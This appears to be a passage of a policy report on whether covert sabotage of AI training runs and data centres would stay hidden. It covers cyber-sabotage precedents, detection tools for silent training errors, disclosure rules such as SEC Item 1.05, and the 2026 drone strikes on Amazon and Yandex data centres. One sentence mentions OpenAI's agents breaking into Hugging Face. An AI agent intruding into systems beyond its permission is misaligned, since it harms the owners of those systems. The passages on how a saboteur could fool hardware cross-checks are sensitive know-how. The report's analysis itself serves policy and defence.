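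The third precedent is a destructive attack on a Ukrainian grain logistics company. Hackers entered its network on 16 July 2025 and erased data on 17 September, according to *Gemeinsam zur Sabotage*, a German-language press release from ESET, the Slovak security firm that investigated. ESET observed the erasure on the day it happened. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that ESET published its findings thirteen months later, on 22 October 2026, and attributed the erasure with high confidence to Sandworm, which Western intelligence agencies have identified as a unit of Russian military intelligence. ESET declined to name the company and couldn't confirm whether the attack had disrupted grain operations, according to Reuters' *Russia-linked hackers used decentralised network in Ukraine cyberattack, ESET says*.

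The company almost certainly noticed the loss of its data, so this attack was not clandestine like the first two, but it shows that an attack can stay out of the news even when the victim and a foreign security firm both know about it. The only public hint came in November 2025, when ESET listed the grain sector among Sandworm's recent targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Deploys New Wiper Malware in Ukraine*. Such incidents are common enough in wartime Ukraine that a single one may attract little notice. Cherepanov (2026), in the conference talk summary *Inside a Sandworm Attack*, counts more than ten destructive Sandworm incidents that ESET investigated in 2025.

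| Operation | Active | Became public | Time hidden | Publicly blamed | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | From autumn 2007 | 2010 | About 3 years | United States and Israel, by the press in 2012 | How far it delayed Iran |
| fast16 | From about 2005, if its makers used it at once | April 2026 | About 20 years | Nobody formally; researchers suspect the United States, Israel or an ally | Its victims and its effect |
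| Attack on a grain company | July to September 2025 | October 2026 | 13 months | Sandworm, by ESET | The company's name and the damage |

The attackers behind Stuxnet and fast16 mainly hid the fact that anyone had acted deliberately. In the Ukrainian case, the culprit's name became public along with the attack, but the extent of the damage is still hidden. An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation would much rather hide that the act was deliberate, because a government can't retaliate for something it believes was an accident.

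### The price of staying hidden

A saboteur who keeps within the normal range of failures can't do much harm. Meta's job on 32,000 chips spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. If an attacker doubled the number of interruptions and each wasted as much time as before, the useful share would fall from about 96 to 92 per cent, and a 90-day run would finish four days late. Eighteen failures a day instead of nine would stand out within days, so the attacker would reveal a lot in exchange for a short delay.

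Each failure wastes more computing time on a larger cluster. With 100,000 chips, the usual method of restarting everything took up to ten minutes, and the cluster would have spent only 44 per cent of its time on useful work. Salpekar and colleagues changed the method so that most of the chips keep working while the affected group recovers. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised the useful share to 80 per cent. They made the change to cope with ordinary faults, but it also reduces what a saboteur can gain by causing more of them.

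Corrupting a run's results, as fast16 was meant to do, could do more damage than stopping the run. Researchers who trust a false result may abandon a good idea and spend months on a bad one. Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage fast16 did, so it is unclear how well this works in practice. The evidence on Stuxnet is better and suggests that its effect was limited. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed at the plant, but Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

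Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop a rival from reaching dominance, which would take a larger effect than that. A slightly worse model wouldn't be enough, because the owner can train another. The attacker would have to spoil one run after another, and each attempt gives the owner a new chance to find out. If the risk of discovery is 20 per cent each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five is discovered is 67 per cent. One discovery would also lead the owner to re-examine earlier runs that had disappointed it.

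Exposure can still help the attacker. According to Zero Day, Iranian engineers began to distrust their own computers and equipment after Stuxnet became public, which also slowed them down. An AI developer that had found one act of sabotage might waste months searching for others.

Investigators are also getting better, partly because companies want to lose less time to accidental faults. Salpekar and colleagues describe 37 interruptions from numerical errors, which Meta's engineers traced to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days, and in one case the clue was 32 consecutive corrupted values in a model with two trillion. Meta has since built a tool that repeats identical training steps on different servers and compares the results. Another tool, which looks for the machine that made a job hang, identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 failures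 that engineers caused deliberately.

Automatic detection of silent errors is less mature. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71 per cent of the faults injected into one small model and 63 per cent of those injected into another, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. A large run takes a step about every 20 seconds, or some 30,000 a week, so the same rate would produce about 19 false alarms a week, against at most one real silent error if Google's estimate for Gemini applies. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, and models this small may be a poor guide to large ones. False alarms also take little extra computing to handle, since the system only repeats the suspicious step before it updates the model.

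These tools check for broken hardware, and a saboteur who altered the software on every machine could make them all give the same wrong answer each time. SentinelOne notes that engineers could have exposed fast16 by checking their calculations on a separate system. But fast16 spread through the local network, which made such a check less likely to help. An AI company that kept an isolated set of machines for comparison would be harder to fool, but it would have to leave expensive chips out of the main run.

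The sabotage also has to stay hidden from later investigators. Zero Day reports that Guerrero-Saade and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk used AI to decipher fast16 after years of failure. Companies that keep the logs and code of old training runs will be able to search them again with better tools, and engineers in 2030 may find sabotage that engineers missed in 2026. By then the delay will have served its purpose, if it ever did, but the government responsible may face the consequences at a worse time.

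Private security firms exposed all three operations in the table. Publishing wins them customers and reputation, and governments don't control when they do it. SentinelOne and Symantec, both based in the United States, published research on a program that their own government or one of its allies had probably written. But *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes SentinelOne's article as a display of American power, so a rival may take even a private disclosure for a message from the state.

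These firms can be slow to publish, and they choose what to leave out. ESET took thirteen months, and Microsoft's *gigawiper anatomy of a destructive backdoor assembled from multiple malware* (2026) appeared in July 2026, although the company had identified the destructive activity in October 2025. Security firms also commonly withhold their customers' names. Above all, they need something to examine. Stuxnet reached them because it spread too far. The first public trace of fast16 was in a set of tools stolen from an American intelligence agency, so it became public through a failure of secrecy by the likely attackers or their allies.

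Outside firms probably see little of the custom software on a frontier training cluster. OpenAI did bring in CrowdStrike after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but by then the break-in was already known. A company with a disappointing model would have to suspect sabotage and then decide that finding out was worth giving outsiders access.

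## What the law makes companies disclose, and when governments can delay it

US securities law gives a listed company only days to tell the public about serious damage by hackers, but it sets no such deadline for damage from a bomb. Other laws require reports that only government officials see.

### Four business days to tell investors

American public companies report important events on Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of that form has covered any cybersecurity incident that a company determines to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company has four business days to file, counted from when it decides that the incident is material rather than from when the breach happens or is discovered. As Christian, Herring and colleagues (2023) explain, the company must make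 that decision without "unreasonable delay". One of the SEC's examples of unreasonable delay is postponing the board committee meeting at which directors would normally decide.

SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter to the SEC from five financial trade associations, quotes the definition of an incident. An incident is an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. The SEC's definition of information systems includes systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a hack of Amazon's machines at New Carlisle could require filings from both Amazon and Anthropic. It also includes physical infrastructure that those systems control, so a hacked cooling system counts.

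Spoiling a training run would count too, because it would damage the integrity of the company's information, but only once the company recognised the sabotage.

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's "nature, scope, and timing" and its actual or reasonably likely material impact. A company that doesn't yet know the impact must say so and amend the filing within four business days of finding out. It can leave out technical details that would hinder repairs. The company doesn't have to say who was responsible. It also doesn't have to say whether anyone acted deliberately, since the SEC has said that an accidental exposure of data can be an unauthorised occurrence. Of the four facts that an attacker may want to hide, the filing reveals that an incident happened and roughly how much damage it did.

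Companies can still get into trouble for leaving out the attacker's identity. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies over how they had described intrusions linked to the SolarWinds hack, a spying campaign that the United States blamed on Russian intelligence. It found that Avaya had misled investors partly by not mentioning that a state was probably responsible, and that Unisys had described break-ins as a hypothetical risk when it knew hackers had already got in. Two Republican commissioners dissented. The SEC now has a Republican chair who wants fewer disclosure rules, and in November 2025 it dropped its case against SolarWinds itself, so a repeat of the Avaya penalty looks unlikely.

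### How large an attack has to be

Item 1.05 has no dollar threshold for materiality. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available to investors. In 1988 it said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

Suppose engineers think there is a 12 per cent chance that a recurring fault is sabotage, as in the invented example above, and that confirmed sabotage would cost the company $50 billion in market value. The expected loss is $6 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the value of a $2 trillion company. For a site owner worth $20 billion that stood to lose $5 billion, the expected loss would be $600 million, or 3 per cent. SEC staff treat 5 per cent as a possible starting point for judging errors in a company's accounts, but they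 warn that smaller errors can matter too. A lawyer for either company could probably defend waiting until the engineers knew more.

The same destroyed hall may therefore be material to a small owner but not to a very large one. Investors might still care about a small loss if it showed that a foreign state could get in at will. That argument is strongest for a company like Anthropic, whose value depends on its next model.

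### What the Attorney General can delay

Under the rule, the US government can delay a filing only if the Attorney General finds that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the filing's due date, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60, but only for national security. After these 120 days, the SEC would have to grant any further delay, and the rule sets no limit on it.

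Skadden (2023), a law firm, points out that asking for a delay doesn't extend the deadline, so a company that has no answer after four business days must file. For that reason, the Department of Justice (2023), in its guidelines on such delays, urges companies to contact the FBI even before they decide whether an incident is material.

Under the guidelines, delay depends on whether disclosing an attack would do harm, regardless of whether the attack itself did. The Department expects that companies can usually describe an incident safely in general terms, and it considers prompt disclosure often good for national security. The grounds for delay include an attack technique for which no fix exists, sensitive government information on the affected system, and repairs that disclosure would undermine. An agency can also propose a delay to protect a secret source or an operation against the hackers.

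The guidelines don't list avoiding a crisis with the attacking state as a reason for delay. An official who wanted to keep an attack quiet for that reason could perhaps use the broad clause on "information relating to U.S. national security". The guidelines don't have the force of law, and the Department alone decides.

Under Item 1.05, a company may delay its filing once the Attorney General agrees, but it doesn't have to. Under the guidelines, an agency that wants silence should find out whether the company would go along. The government can't use this rule to silence an unwilling company, and that limit matters more for secrecy than the number of days a filing can be delayed.

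The Attorney General can also hold back only part of the information. The Department gives the example of a filing that says when an incident happened but omits its nature and scope. After an attack on a data centre, investors might learn that a hall had been out of service since a certain date, but not that somebody had broken into its controls. Officials would know much more. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the FBI's review of a request covers the suspected or confirmed identity of the attackers, which the public filing can leave out.

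The Department has used the power but has not published how many times. In June 2024 Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said it had delayed disclosures "on a number of occasions". The best-documented case is AT&T, which learned on 19 April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The records covered nearly all its mobile customers. The Department allowed a delay on 9 May and again on 5 June, and AT&T disclosed the incident on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the claim. SEC staff then asked whether the incident was material, since AT&T had reported no material impact on its operations. AT&T replied that whether an incident is material and whether it has a material impact on operations are separate questions.

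AT&T could stay silent for 84 days because the stolen records remained with the hackers and customers noticed nothing. An outage at a data hall would be harder to hide for that long. Even the full 120-day delay is shorter than the more than seven months during which the US government publicly said nothing about what Israel had bombed at al-Kibar.

### An exemption that covers only the books

Section 13(b)(3)(A) of the Securities Exchange Act contains an exemption for matters concerning national security. Congress passed it in 1977 together with section 13(b)(2), which requires companies to keep accurate books and a system of internal accounting controls. The exemption removes only the duties and liability under 13(b)(2), so it does not give the president a general power to keep corporate information secret.

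Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act protects a person who cooperates with the head of a federal agency on a national security matter, but only if the agency head has issued a specific written directive under presidential authority. Each directive must state the facts that justify it and expires after a year unless renewed in writing. The agency must also send the congressional intelligence committees a yearly summary. In May 2006 President George W. Bush authorized the Director of National Intelligence to issue such directives.

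A cloud company that secretly built computers for an intelligence agency could use a directive to record the cost under a vague heading, and a victim of sabotage might record its repairs the same way. The victim would still have to file under Item 1.05, because that duty comes from section 13(a), and the anti-fraud rules would still apply to whatever it told investors. Misleading entries would also carry over into the published accounts, which the exemption doesn't cover. Nobody would notice the difference if the loss were small, but the exemption is of little use for hiding a large one.

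SEC Rule 0-6 helps the government more, because it forbids companies to put classified information in their filings. But under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They could classify an intelligence report that names the attacker, but not a company's own knowledge that its chips have overheated. The findings of a joint investigation by the company and the FBI would be harder to divide in this way.

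### Will Item 1.05 survive?

Banks want the SEC to withdraw the rule. The five associations behind the SIFMA letter petitioned for this in May 2025. They asked again in April 2026, after SEC chair Paul Atkins invited comments on Regulation S-K, the agency's main set of disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. They argue that companies must already disclose material incidents under the general rules, so hacking needs no rule of its own. They also say that detailed accounts of a company's defences help attackers, and that firms should give such information to regulators in confidence.

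In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not reported the break-in. The SEC's disclosure rule, Item 1.05, had not yet taken effect, but a state that wanted its attack known could try filing a similar complaint without claiming responsibility.

By late November 2026 the SEC had not withdrawn Item 1.05. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published on 23 November, describes a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K and several formal proposals. Its account of disclosure reform mentions no proposal to withdraw the rule, though the review could still produce one.

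In May the SEC (2026) separately proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Suppose a missile hits a data centre on 2 March 2027, just after the owner has filed its annual report. A large company's next quarterly report would be due by 10 May, 69 days later. With half-yearly reports and the same 40 days to prepare them, it would be due by 9 August, 160 days after the strike. If the SEC adopted this proposal and also dropped Item 1.05, a company that had been hacked could wait just as long to disclose it, unless another duty applied.

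### Missiles, fires and general duties

A missile or an ordinary fire can make a company's systems unavailable, but neither happens "on or conducted through" those systems in the sense of a cybersecurity rule. A lawyer could argue that a missile strike is an unauthorised occurrence on a server, but few would expect the SEC to agree. Item 1.05 was therefore not the reason Amazon confirmed the drone damage in the Gulf in March 2026, which the next section examines.

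The closest equivalent is Item 2.06 of the same form. If a company concludes that accounting rules require a material write-down of an asset, it has four business days to report the amount, the asset and the facts that led to the conclusion. The filing would reveal the cause, because the company could not explain a write-down of burnt chips without mentioning the fire. But the company need not file separately if it reaches the conclusion while preparing its next periodic report and discloses the write-down there. It also need not file if it finds that the loss is too small to be material.

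SIFMA's letter lists the parts of a company's periodic reports that would cover a serious attack of any kind, including the sections on legal proceedings, risk factors and the company's financial condition. A large company must file its annual report within 60 days after the end of its financial year. A company would probably mention a destroyed campus in these reports, but the loss of a single data hall might appear only as higher repair costs.

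The anti-fraud rules, chiefly Rule 10b-5, prohibit false and misleading statements but don't create a general duty to disclose. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors can't sue over pure silence under the rule's ban on misleading statements, even where another SEC rule required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over half-truths, which are statements made misleading by what they leave out. A company that said nothing about a missile strike would therefore be fairly safe from such a suit, but it would lose that protection if it announced that operations were normal. A company keeping a material secret also can't safely buy back its own shares, and managers who know the secret can't sell theirs.

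Stock exchanges have the broadest rule. Nasdaq, where Amazon and Anthropic trade, requires its companies to promptly disclose any material information that would be expected to affect the value of their shares, whatever the cause. It allows exceptions in unusual circumstances, for instance when the company can keep the matter confidential and publicity would harm its plans. Investors generally can't sue to enforce the rule. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation imposes a similar legal duty on companies on European exchanges, and also lets them delay disclosure if they have a legitimate interest in waiting and can keep the information confidential.

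### Companies without public shareholders

Item 1.05 applies to any company that files reports with the SEC, including some that have sold only bonds to the public. It doesn't apply to OpenAI while it stays private and has no publicly sold bonds. OpenAI could lawfully keep its staff-forum breach secret in 2023, and Item 1.05 would not have required disclosure even if it had been in force. A foreign company with a US listing has a lighter duty. It uses Form 6-K and mainly has to repeat in the United States what it has made public elsewhere.

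Private companies still can't lie to the people who buy their shares, since Rule 10b-5 covers private sales too. If an attack had just disabled one of OpenAI's main sites, the company would have to be careful about what it told investors in a funding round. Loan agreements and customer contracts often require companies to report serious damage, though usually in confidence.

A private company may also depend on a public one. At Abilene, Oracle owns the hardware that OpenAI uses, so if hackers disabled it, Oracle would have to decide whether Item 1.05 required disclosure, whatever OpenAI preferred. Oracle could describe the loss without naming its tenant, although most readers would guess that it was OpenAI.

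### Reports that only officials see

Governments also collect reports that they don't publish. The broadest American scheme is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. The Act exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests. If a company doesn't report, CISA can issue a subpoena, which the Attorney General can enforce in court.

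CIRCIA's reporting requirements do not bind anyone yet. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that its 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would almost certainly include large technology companies. The Act, much like the SEC, defines an incident by its effect on information and information systems, so the definition fits hacking but not bombing. Defence contractors must already report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident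 Reporting Mandates*.

California and New York have laws written for AI developers, but these have almost nothing to do with sabotage of a data centre. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The list of incidents covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. Theft or alteration of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

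Under SB 53, a saboteur could therefore ruin a training run or burn down a campus without the developer having to report it. The developer of the attacker's AI might have to report, however, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if it does more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

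The EU's NIS2 directive covers cloud and data-centre providers, among many others, and defines an incident by the loss of data or service, whatever the cause. Its security duties extend to the physical surroundings of a company's systems, so a provider must report a fire or missile strike that causes significant disruption. The provider must send a national authority or incident-response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must indicate whether the provider suspects a malicious act, such as sabotage. After consulting the company, the authority can inform the public if this would help deal with the incident or is otherwise in the public interest.

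The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, with 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act mainly covers harm that AI systems cause, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that follows the code would probably have to report hackers who broke in to steal or alter a model, but probably not a bombing.

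| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Confidential? | Status in November 2026 | Hacked data centre | Bombed data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | CISA | 72 hours | Yes | Not in force; final rule under review | Yes, if substantial | Almost certainly not |
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yes, exempt from public-records requests | In force since January 2026 | Only if altered or stolen weights lead to death or injury | No |
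| RAISE Act (New York) | State office for frontier AI | 72 hours | Largely, on California's model | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | No |
| NIS2 (EU) | National authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Mostly, but the authority can inform the public | In force through national laws, some of them late | Yes, if significant | Yes, if significant |
| AI Act (EU) | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Sometimes | Rarely |

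Chinese rules, which set even shorter deadlines for reports to the state, belong with the comparison of countries later on.

Confidential reports help a government that wants to keep an attack quiet, because it learns of the attack early and can talk to the company before the public finds out. But they also increase the number of people who know. An American cloud company with European customers may have to tell an EU authority within a day, and the US Attorney General has no power over what that authority does next.

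### Tampered cooling controls, February 2027

The law firm WilmerHale reports in *Data Center Security* (2026) that in October 2026 attackers got into the refrigeration controls of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until stores had to throw away stock. Something similar could happen to a data centre, whose chips need constant cooling.

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 temperature alarms go off in one data hall of a Nasdaq-listed American cloud company, and thousands of chips shut down or fail. On Tuesday investigators find that an intruder changed the settings of the cooling controls. On Friday the executives conclude that the incident is material. The company's financial year ends in December, and some of its European customers lost service.

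| Date in 2027 | What is due | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 February | NIS2 early warning, including any suspicion of a malicious act | An EU authority |
| Friday 5 February | Fuller NIS2 notification; also a CIRCIA report if the rule is in force as drafted | The EU authority; CISA |
| Thursday 11 February | Form 8-K under Item 1.05 | The public |
| Monday 1 March | Annual report | The public |
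| Friday 5 March | NIS2 final report | The EU authority |
| Saturday 13 March | End of the first possible delay of the 8-K | |
| Monday 12 April | End of the second | |
| Friday 11 June | End of the third, unless the SEC allows more | |

The company would have to report in its 8-K that someone had gained unauthorised access to the cooling controls at one of its data centres, when this happened, that a hall was out of service, and what it expected to lose. If it had no estimate yet, it would say so and amend the filing later. It wouldn't have to name the site, the tenant, the make of the controllers or the suspected attacker. If the intruder had cut a coolant pipe by hand instead, Item 1.05 would not apply, and the company could probably wait until its annual report to disclose the damage.

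To delay the filing, the company or a federal agency would have to contact the FBI almost immediately, and the Attorney General would have to decide by 11 February. A request for the second delay would be due by 8 March, five business days before the first ran out. With all three delays, the public might first read about the incident in an 8-K on 11 June, 130 days after the alarms.

The annual report would cause problems long before that, because it is due on 1 March and the Attorney General's delay covers only the disclosure that Item 1.05 requires. Even if the company left the incident out, it would have to describe its main risks. If it called an attack on its cooling systems something that *might* happen, it would be doing what the SEC fined Unisys for. Its auditors would also ask whether the accounts needed a note about damage after the end of the year.

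The tenant might be a listed AI developer with its own duty to disclose under Item 1.05. If it decided on Monday 8 February that the loss of computing capacity was material to its business, its filing would be due on Friday 12 February. Delaying this filing too would require the Attorney General's approval, and the developer would have to want the delay.

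## What satellites, network data and customers revealed about the 2026 strikes

Amazon's customers knew something was wrong within two hours of the drone damage in the Gulf because their own services had stopped working, though no securities rule required Amazon to tell the public that day. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres. Their owners said much less than Amazon had, but outsiders worked out within hours what had happened to the first data centre.

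### Amazon in the Gulf, March to September

At about 12:30 UTC (16:30 in Dubai) on 1 March, something struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon reports faults on its public AWS Health Dashboard, and other firms copy these notices automatically, so there is a record of how Amazon's explanation changed. Several of the times below come from two such copies, IsDown's *Increased error rates UAE* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones, each made up of one or more data centres that have their own power and stand some distance from the other zones.

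| Time (UTC) | Time since the hit | What Amazon told customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 14:09 | 1 h 40 min | A "localized power issue" had affected one UAE zone |
| 1 March, 17:41 | 5 h 10 min | "Objects" had struck the data centre and caused sparks and a fire |
| 2 March, 05:56 | 17 h 25 min | It was investigating errors in Bahrain |
| 2 March, 08:52 | 20 h 20 min | The "localized power issue" now affected two UAE zones |
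| 3 March, 00:19 | 35 h 50 min | Drone strikes had damaged three facilities |
| 4 March, 04:55 | 64 h 25 min | Further updates would go privately to affected customers |

For the first five hours, Amazon's notices could have described a failed transformer. The morning after its post about objects, Amazon still called the problem a power issue. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* linked the outage to the Iranian attacks on the UAE, but Amazon would not confirm this and referred the reporters to its dashboard. Amazon may not have known what the objects were. Firefighters had shut off the power, and Amazon was waiting for permission to turn it back on.

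Amazon named the cause in a post at 4:19 p.m. Pacific time on 2 March, already 3 March in the Gulf. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) quotes the post, in which Amazon said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it too. Amazon listed structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires. It attributed all this to "the ongoing conflict" but did not say whose drones they were.

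Iran's Revolutionary Guards then claimed to have attacked data centres that supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to an article from Georgia Tech. Outsiders could not check whether the data centres did such work. The article cites researchers at Just Security, a law and policy website, who pointed out that Amazon would have needed special authorisation to keep US military data in the Gulf. They did not know whether Amazon had it.

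Amazon volunteered less about each later strike. On 23 March a second zone in Bahrain failed at 13:07:27 UTC, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from Alkira, a networking company that uses Amazon's computers. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed drone activity that day, but only in reply to a Reuters reporter, and had not updated its status page by night.

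On 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry announced that civil defence teams were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but it did not name the company. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that it was Amazon, which did not immediately comment (Pattanaik, 2026). Amazon declined to comment on what Egypt Independent (2026) describes as a second Iranian missile attack on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain.

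As the spring went on, Amazon also had fewer customers to notify about outages, and fewer customers could report them. It had been urging customers since March to move their work out of the region, and most had done so before the whole Bahrain region became unavailable in April, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

The full extent of the damage took longest to emerge. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, Amazon said it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones. Customers who had kept data only there had lost it (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Amazon said the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what its systems could withstand. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

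At least one customer had already published part of this. MongoDB is a database company that runs its service on Amazon's computers, among others. Its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) warned, in an update posted no later than 3 September, that there were "currently no recovery options" for data held only in Bahrain.

### Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte in October

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine and also offers taxis, payments, online shopping and cloud computing. Its data centre in Sasovo, a town in the Ryazan region, had two of its three supercomputers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*, these were Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, which Yandex had used to train its language models. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but would rank about 101st now, so Sasovo was important to Russian AI but far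 from the frontier. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA's *Пробитий дах і сліди пожежі* (2026) gives the data centre's capacity as 12 megawatts. The New Carlisle campus has more than eighty times as much.

Power problems began in one zone of Yandex's cloud at about 1:31 a.m. Moscow time on 8 October. Yandex told customers about an "incident" and advised them to move their work elsewhere, but did not mention drones. Exilenova+ and ASTRA, which collect open-source evidence, identified the burning site as the Yandex data centre, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Ukraine's military had not yet confirmed the strike.

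The regional governor, Pavel Malkov, announced that air defences had shot down two drones and that the roof of "one of the enterprises" in the Sasovo district had caught fire. He did not name the enterprise, but in 2022 he had publicly described the Yandex complex in Sasovo as a high-tech facility with tens of thousands of servers, so anyone who found those remarks could guess which enterprise he meant.

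Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported just after noon that the data centre had stopped working completely. Yandex's press office confirmed the shutdown, and the newspaper Kommersant reported that the company had also mentioned a fire after a drone attack, according to UA.News' *Satellite images have captured damage to Yandex's data center in Russia*. Yandex's shares fell 3.4 per cent in Moscow after the first reports of the fire.

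At first the intended target was unclear because the data centre shares its grounds with Sasta, a machine-tool plant under British sanctions that supplies the defence industry. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) described the strike that afternoon as an attack on the plant. Ukraine hit Yandex's data centre in Kaluga the next day and the one in Vladimir on 11 October. With three Yandex sites hit in four days, coincidence was unlikely.

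Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), published on 22 October, is the source for the dates of all five strikes. Drones struck a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, in Balakovo on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte in St Petersburg on 18 October. Associated Press found all three owners "coy" about the damage, but their customers were more open about the disruption. People could not collect orders or reach their taxi passengers, and courts that handle commercial disputes reportedly postponed hearings. The state news agency RIA Novosti, which might otherwise have played down the outage, also went offline for a time.

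The strike on Sberbank left much less evidence. A senior manager said that it had not affected the bank's operations, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), an Armenian news report. The claim is plausible because Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026) describes the site as still under construction, and damage to a building without customers need not interrupt anyone's service. Nor would customers lose service if an attack hit a campus that a company used only to train its next model.

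### How much of each attack came out

The table scores the first strike in each campaign against the four facts that an attacker may want to hide.

| Fact | Amazon, UAE, 1 March | Yandex, Sasovo, 8 October |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened | Under 2 hours, from Amazon | The same night, from Yandex and open-source groups |
| It was deliberate | About 36 hours from Amazon, sooner from the press | The same day, from open-source groups and the press |
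| Who did it | The press named Iran before Amazon named drones; Iran's claim followed | The press named Ukraine the same day; an unnamed official spoke within a week |
| How much damage | Structural damage after 36 hours, permanent loss of data after 198 days | Roof damage within 2 days, about a third of the building after a week; the fate of the supercomputers still unknown on 22 October |

In both cases the first three facts were public within days, even though Amazon was fairly open and Yandex was not. The extent of the damage came out slowly and in pieces. Yandex gave no figures, and a week after the Sasovo strike Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told reporters that nobody really knew how bad the damage was. He assumed it was serious because two of the data centres were still switched off. An attacker trying to learn how far it had set back a rival's AI programme would have found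 little more than that in the news.

Neither Iran nor Ukraine tried to hide its attacks. Iran claimed responsibility for its strikes. Ukraine hit five sites in eleven days after Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, and an unnamed senior official familiar with the operation said it was meant to show the Russians that Ukraine could do the same. These were open strikes in wartime, so they are much weaker evidence about a covert attack in peacetime.

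The war also affected how people interpreted the evidence. To take invented numbers, suppose that one data-centre fire in 1,000 is an attack in peacetime, but nine in ten are in a city under missile fire. Then suppose somebody finds a clue, such as a suspicious hole in the roof, that is 100 times as likely after an attack as after an accident. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack rises to 99.9 per cent in the city under fire but only to about 9 per cent in peacetime. This illustrates why journalists could blame Iran within hours on the strength of a power failure. In Indiana, people would have taken the same notice about a "localized power issue" at face value.

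The war also led governments and satellite companies to restrict information that they would probably have left available in peacetime, so disclosure in other cases could be faster than it was in these.

### What satellite images can show

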